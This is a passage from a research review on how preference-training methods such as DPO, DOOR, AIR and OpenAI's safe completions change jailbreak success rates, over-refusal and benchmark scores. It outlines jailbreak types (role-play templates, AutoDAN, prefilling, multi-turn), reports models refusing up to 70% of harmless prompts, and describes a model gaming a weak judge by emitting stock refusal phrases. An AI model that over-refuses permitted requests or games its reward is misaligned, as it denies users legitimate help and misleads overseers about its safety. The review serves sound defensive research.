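Developers who start from an existing base model can choose which requests to use in preference training and what the training rewards, but they can't change how the model learned to represent disguised requests during pretraining. Several research groups have changed the requests, the training objective, or both, and measured the effect on the attack success rate (ASR). Not all of them measured whether over-refusal increased or general ability declined.

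### Training on direct requests only

The simplest test is to train a model on direct requests alone and see what else it refuses. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) did this in *QA-LIGN* as a baseline for their own method. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Uncensored, a modified version of Meta's model that readily answers harmful requests, and trained it with DPO on 1,600 direct requests. The chosen responses came from Meta's safety-trained version and the rejected ones from the uncensored model.

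The table shows the ASR on HarmBench before training and after 800 training steps, with Llama Guard 3 as judge. The jailbreak templates are human-written passages, such as role-play instructions, placed around a harmful request to get the model to comply. AutoDAN automatically searches for readable prompts with the same purpose.

| Form of the request | ASR before | ASR after DPO | Relative reduction |
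|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80.3% | 49.7% | 38% |
| In a human-written jailbreak template | 76.9% | 46.4% | 40% |
| With AutoDAN | 92.7% | 80.3% | 13% |

DPO on direct requests removed about the same share of failures for direct requests as for those in human-written templates, but a much smaller share for AutoDAN prompts. Part of that difference comes from the starting rates, as in the MiJaBench experiments. The odds of a safe response rose about fourfold for direct requests and human-written templates, and threefold for AutoDAN, so the training may have affected all three to a similar degree.

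These templates leave the harmful request in plain words, so a model that had only learned to react to alarming words could still refuse it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about requests in bland language. After training, the model still did not refuse half of the direct requests, so it is a poor stand-in for what a commercial developer would release. Dineen and colleagues report that smaller training batches might have made the model safer, but with too great a loss of helpfulness on innocent prompts.

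The version they used had little measurable downside. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 8.7% to 10.3% on a set of everyday questions from different cultures, and from 1.3% to 2.7% on 100 difficult prompts from OR-Bench. The model's score on school mathematics was about four points higher than before the training.

Dineen and colleagues proposed a method that uses the same 1,600 requests but a different reward. Another model checks each response against a list of 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and a serious safety violation limits the total score. The model in training also learns to draft, criticise and revise its response. After only 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the attack success rate fell by 25% on direct requests, 35% on human-written templates and 43% on AutoDAN.

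Training on direct requests can therefore give substantial protection against AutoDAN if the objective is different. The comparison with DPO somewhat favors the new method, which also had 500 examples of drafting and revising, and the judge saw only its revised answers. But Dineen and colleagues counted any response without a revision as harmful, which may have raised the method's ASR. The trained model refused fewer than 1% of the harmless prompts and kept its general abilities, but checking every training response against so many questions takes a lot of computation. The model also still wrote unsafe drafts after training, so a developer would have to hide them from users.

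### Adding disguised requests

A developer can also put disguised requests into the training data. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, built the Egida dataset from 2,949 harmful requests in nine public collections. They put each request into 20 attack styles, then split the topics and the styles into non-overlapping training and test sets. The training styles included stories, program code and the past tense. The test styles included prompts that tell the model to play an assistant without rules. The training topics included cybercrime, hate and self-harm, and the test topics were illegal weapons and drugs, non-violent crime, and health.

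They further trained four finished chat models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The rejected responses were each model's own unsafe answers to the training prompts. The chosen responses were safe replies that two unrelated models had written to the plain versions of the requests. This gave 2,153 to 6,410 pairs per model.

DPO on these pairs lowered the ASR on the unseen topics and styles by 10 to 30 percentage points. Three of the four models made most of their gains in the first 2,000 pairs. After 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was already safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The larger models had been safer before this training, but how much a model improved depended more on its family than on its size. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues estimate that computing for one training run would cost about $3 for a small model and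 $20 for a large one.

This is good evidence that DPO on some jailbreaks can protect against others, but the test was easier than the strict division between training and test data suggests. All four models had already had safety training, which probably covered weapons, drugs and fraud, so the test topics were not entirely new to them. One of the test styles came from the same attack method as two of the training styles. Because the test changed topic and style together, it can't show whether the protection carried over more easily to new topics or to new styles.

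Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also varied the number of topics and styles in the training data. More variety sometimes helped, but not significantly, and the number of pairs mattered more. This is a little surprising, since a wider range of rewordings should overlap with more of the requests the model later receives. Many jailbreak templates may be similar enough that training on a few gives most of the benefit of training on the rest. The tests did not include everyday rewordings such as slang, for which variety might matter more.

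The side effects depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-70B became the safest of the four, but after training on about 4,000 pairs it refused more than 20% of harmless requests on both parts of OR-Bench. Its written answers to general-knowledge questions also matched the reference answers much less closely, although its multiple-choice scores did not fall. The other three models' refusal rates stayed fairly stable. With 50,000 pairs, however, Llama-3.1-8B refused 35% of OR-Bench's main set and 70% of its hard set. Qwen-2.5-72B barely changed at that size, but with 100,000 pairs its general benchmark score fell by about 10%. The refusal figures are approximate because the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can also appear in helpful answers.

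They advise developers not to mix ordinary preference data into safety training, because every mixture they tried gave a higher ASR than safety data alone. But they didn't measure over-refusal in this experiment, and the data they added came from a general collection rather than from harmless requests that look dangerous. In the past-tense experiment, changing the share of ordinary conversations had a large effect on over-refusal, so a small increase in the ASR could be worth accepting to reduce over-refusal.

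### DPO after safety fine-tuning

The strongest evidence that safety from preference training extends to ordinary rewordings comes from a baseline in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on 16,000 general and 4,000 safety examples, applied ordinary DPO, and tested the models on SORRY-Bench. Its writing styles are rewordings such as slang and misspellings. The last column gives the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

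| Model | Original requests | Writing styles | Other languages | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.9% → 6.6% | 31.9% → 5.8% | 50.3% → 26.4% | 43.8% → 41.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.1% → 2.7% | 19.0% → 2.1% | 15.5% → 1.2% | 52.0% → 50.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% → 2.5% | 13.9% → 1.4% | 15.6% → 1.8% | 60.5% → 58.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% → 3.2% | 37.2% → 1.2% | 52.9% → 13.4% | 48.3% → 41.5% |

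DPO protected the models about as well against requests reworded in different writing styles as against the original requests. For Llama-2-7B, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 85% on the originals and 82% on the rewordings. For the other three models, the reduction was slightly larger on the rewordings (89% to 97%) than on the originals (85% to 94%).

Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B had an ASR of 78.2% on the original requests and 65.1% on the writing styles. The reductions from that starting point would be 92% and 91%, but they would include failures that SFT had removed before DPO.

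In other languages, DPO removed only 47% of Llama-2-7B's failures and 75% of Mistral's, compared with around 90% for the two newer Llama models. The earlier SFT had lowered Llama-2-7B's ASR in these languages from 60.5% to 50.3%, a smaller improvement than on the original requests.

The paper is not entirely clear about its training prompts, and how far this result bears on direct requests depends on them. According to its appendix, the ordinary DPO baseline used preference data from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers. The main text mentions only WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts as the source of DPO data, apparently for the new method. If the baseline also used those prompts, it was trained on disguised requests, and its success on milder rewordings would be less surprising.

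SORRY-Bench also includes persuasive versions of its requests, but the 85% reduction on these for Llama-2-7B is weak evidence because two studies disagree about the effect of persuasion. Hu and colleagues report that a finished Mistral 7B chat model answered 67% of the original requests and only 15% of the persuasive versions. Xie and colleagues, who created the benchmark, found that persuasion made a Mistral 7B model comply more often. The studies may have used different versions of the model or scored responses differently.

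DPO lowered the MMLU scores of the three Llama models by one to three points. Mistral seems to have lost almost seven, but its score and standard deviation after DPO are identical to Llama-2-7B's, which suggests a copying error in the table. Hu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so some of the gains could come from refusing anything that resembles a harmful request. Neither SORRY-Bench nor a multiple-choice knowledge test like MMLU would detect this.

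### Reasoning before refusing

Hu and colleagues mainly aimed to make models work out why a request is harmful. They had GPT-4o add an explanation to each SFT example, so that the model learned to reason before answering. For Llama-2-7B, this lowered the attack success rate after SFT from 43.9% to 14.1% on the original requests and from 50.3% to 7.8% in other languages. The explanations protected the model much better in other languages than adding DPO to ordinary SFT had.

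In about 15% of the remaining failures, the reasoning and the answer did not match. Sometimes the model reasoned correctly and then gave an unsafe answer, and sometimes it did the reverse. Ordinary DPO treats the reasoning and the answer as one response, so it can't concentrate on whichever part went wrong. Alignment-Weighted DPO calculates a separate loss for each part:

loss = w₁ × DPO loss on the reasoning + w₂ × DPO loss on the answer

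The weights are based on GPT-4o's scores for how harmful each part is, from 0 to 1. Suppose the reasoning scores 0.1 in the chosen response and 0.2 in the rejected one, while the answer scores 0.1 and 0.9. The differences are 0.1 for the reasoning and 0.8 for the answer, so the reasoning's weight, w₁, is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and the answer's weight, w₂, is about 0.89. Training then focuses mostly on correcting the answer. The model itself writes five responses to each prompt, and the researchers keep pairs whose overall harm scores differ by more than 0.5.

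With this method, Llama-2-7B had an ASR of 8.4% on the original requests, 4.7% on versions in other writing styles and 4.1% on versions in other languages. The weighting itself probably contributed little. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data with and without the weights, the ASR on the original requests was 1.8% either way. The average over all versions was 1.8% without the weights and 0.8% with them, but about four fifths of that difference came from encoded requests, where the unweighted results varied widely.

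This stage of training changed the MMLU score by about a point or less for three of the four models, and lowered it by three points for Llama-3.2-3B. The results also depended on the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. When the researchers made it five times as high for Llama-3.2-3B, the ASR on the original requests rose from 1.1% to 8.0%, and the MMLU score fell from 48.5% to 26.1%, which is close to guessing. They did not measure over-refusal for this method either.

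### Separating refusal from suppression

Some researchers attribute DPO's weakness to its loss. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues mainly that DPO stops strengthening a refusal too early. The gradient weight shrinks as the margin between the refusal and the harmful answer grows, even if most of that margin comes from suppressing the harmful answer and the refusal is still unlikely.

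For example, with β = 0.1, log-ratios of +10 for the refusal and −40 for the harmful answer give a margin of 5 and a gradient weight of 0.007. Further training on this pair would barely strengthen the refusal, even though four fifths of the margin came from making one particular harmful answer less likely.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that DPO's updates could raise the probability of responses outside the preference pair. Their analysis shows only that this can happen, but the falling refusal rates that Razin and colleagues observed are an example of it.

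Their alternative, DOOR, has one term for the refusal and another for the harmful answer:

loss = −log π(refusal | request and start of harmful answer) − (2/β) × log σ(−β × log-ratio of harmful answer)

The first term is SFT on refusals. It keeps raising the probability of the refusal until the refusal is likely, even if the harmful answer is already rare. The second term makes the harmful answer less likely, and its effect weakens as that answer becomes rarer. During training, the researchers also add the first few words of a harmful answer after the request, so that the model learns to stop and refuse even after it has started to answer.

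A second version, W-DOOR, puts more weight on the words that turn a response into a refusal, such as "cannot". It identifies them by comparing each word's probability under a safety-trained model with its probability under the reference model. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. In the multi-turn attack, the attacker starts with harmless messages and moves towards a harmful request.

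| Training | Prefilling ASR | Automated suffix ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Common-sense score | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 57.7% | 40.9% |
| SFT on refusals | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 56.4% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 56.4% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 56.5% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 57.3% | 44.0% |

DOOR did much better than DPO against prefilling, but so did SFT on refusals with the same kind of partial answers. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training the refusal directly. Menezes and colleagues likewise succeeded with SFT after DPO had failed. DOOR's term for suppressing harmful answers helped more against the automated suffixes than against prefilling.

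Protection was strongest against the kind of attack that most resembled the training data, which contained no long conversations. W-DOOR removed 94% of the prefilling failures but only 14% of the multi-turn failures, though on the smaller Gemma-2-2B it removed 37% of the multi-turn failures. Of the three attacks, the multi-turn attack is the closest to an indirect request, because no single message has to state the whole aim. Zhao and colleagues did not test plain rewordings such as slang or the past tense, so their results don't show whether either version of DOOR would help with those.

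Neither version lowered Llama's common-sense test score much. Gemma's score fell about three points with both, compared with six with DPO. The over-refusal results are less clear. The refusal rate before any added training was about 41%, which is surprisingly high for harmless prompts and may include XSTest's harmful ones, which a model should refuse. The reported rates are also identical for the two models, at 40.7% with DOOR and 44.0% with W-DOOR. If the figures are right, W-DOOR made Llama refuse slightly more often, but DOOR did not.

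### Linking versions of the same request

The training objective can also directly penalise a model for treating versions of a request differently. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, group prompts that have the same underlying aim. Some prompts in a group are anchors, which have a fixed format such as multiple choice, so that a simple rule can check the answer. The others are open-ended and include common jailbreak templates, so a language model has to judge the answers, and it can make mistakes.

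Training can penalise the squared difference between a model's average rewards on the anchors and on the open-ended prompts. When the average is higher on the anchors, the model can reduce this penalty either by improving on the open-ended prompts or by getting worse on the anchors. For example, if the averages are 0.9 on the anchors and 0.5 on the open-ended prompts, moving both to 0.7 removes the penalty but makes the model less reliable on the anchors, where the researchers could measure it best.

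Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR) changes one detail:

penalty = (average reward on open-ended prompt − average reward on anchors, held fixed)²

Because the update treats the anchor average as a constant, the penalty no longer rewards the model for getting worse on the anchors. It pulls the open-ended reward towards 0.9. If the open-ended reward rises above the anchor reward, perhaps because the model's responses fool the judge, the penalty pushes it back down.

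Wang and colleagues added AIR to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the average for that prompt. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B on a mixture of safety, moral and mathematical problems, with safety requests from AdvBench. All the methods they compared used the same groups of prompts, so differences in results come from the objective, not the data.

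The main measure is group accuracy, which counts a group as correct only if the model responds correctly to every prompt in it. A model with an independent 90% chance of responding correctly to each of four prompts would have a group accuracy of only 66%. The table gives the safety results. The new prompts came from different generating models and a different method of construction.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar prompts | Group accuracy, familiar prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Group accuracy, new prompts |
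|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 96.9% | 71.2% | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| GRPO with the two-way penalty | 82.2% | 35.4% | 62.3% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with AIR | 98.5% | 84.6% | 88.2% | 60.8% |

The paper's headline gains of 12.71% and 33.49% are percentage-point increases in group accuracy, averaged across safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. For safety alone, group accuracy rose by about 13 points on familiar prompts and 47 on new ones. When new prompts were scored individually, the error rate fell from 27.0% to 11.8%. Adding the two-way penalty gave worse results than GRPO alone, as expected from the argument about anchors.

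The model trained with ordinary GRPO had seen several versions of each request in training, but it still responded correctly to every version in only 14% of the new groups. So varied data alone were not enough in this experiment, and the objective made a large difference. AIR also moved the model's internal representations of the prompts in a group closer together, reducing their average distance to the group's centre from 86.5 to 71.5. According to Im and Li's analysis, that should help protection carry over between wordings. But the distance would also fall if AIR made all the representations smaller.

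Wang and colleagues also tested the method with a deliberately poor judge. For open-ended prompts, they gave full reward to any response that contained a stock refusal phrase. The model trained with GRPO alone learned to satisfy this rule without becoming safe by a stronger judge's standards, while the model trained with AIR became much safer. A developer with an unreliable reward model might therefore benefit from even a few prompts whose answers a rule can check.

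AIR depends on good anchors. Mou and colleagues found that many models were worse at recognising the safe option in a multiple-choice question than at writing a safe response. If performance on the anchors is poor, the penalty could limit improvement in the open-ended responses. AIR hardly changed accuracy on familiar mathematics problems (93.8% without it and 93.6% with it) and improved accuracy on new ones from 82.3% to 88.5%. The experiments did not measure over-refusal, so it is unknown whether the model now also refuses harmless requests written in a jailbreak style.

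### Rewarding safe content

All the DPO methods above teach a model to prefer refusals or other safe replies to harmful requests. When a request is ambiguous, the model has to decide whether the user means harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics when it read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when the opening words made the aim sound more dangerous.

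OpenAI's alternative still starts with SFT, in which the model learns to choose between a full answer, a limited answer without operational details, and a refusal that offers a safer alternative. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one reward model scores the response's safety from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness on the same scale:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a full set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.2 and 1, for a reward of 0.2, while a safe answer with useful general advice might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model can therefore do well without guessing the user's intent correctly, as long as it recognises which details would be dangerous. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of why the model can't assist. Intent still matters when the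 user openly expresses a wish to cause harm, because OpenAI's policy then requires a refusal.

OpenAI isolated the effect of this training by making two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. They had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, but one was trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. OpenAI tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. An automatic grader classified the intent of each prompt as benign, unclear or malicious.

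Safe completion improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and left it about the same on the other two groups. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, although OpenAI thinks the additional failures were probably less serious. The safe-completion model's unsafe responses were generally less harmful than the refusal model's. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mainly because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of flat refusals.

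People who had not seen OpenAI's policy gave similar verdicts on responses to 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses. They found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%.

The differences between released models were larger. GPT-5 was 9 points safer than o3 on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points safer on malicious ones. On questions about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was more capable and had different training data, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

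Safe completion seems, if anything, to reduce over-refusal, since helpfulness also rose slightly on benign prompts. In the controlled comparison on 620 biology prompts, which included some harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety. The main experiments did not test general abilities such as mathematics.

The controlled comparison is the most relevant of these experiments to indirect requests, because the largest safety gain came where the intent was unclear. But OpenAI did not test different wordings of the same request, so it is unknown how much safety still depends on wording, if at all. A limited answer is safe only if it leaves out the dangerous details. Uppaal and colleagues found that limited answers were often still unsafe, so rewarding partial help depends on a grader that can recognise those details even when the response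 sounds cautious.
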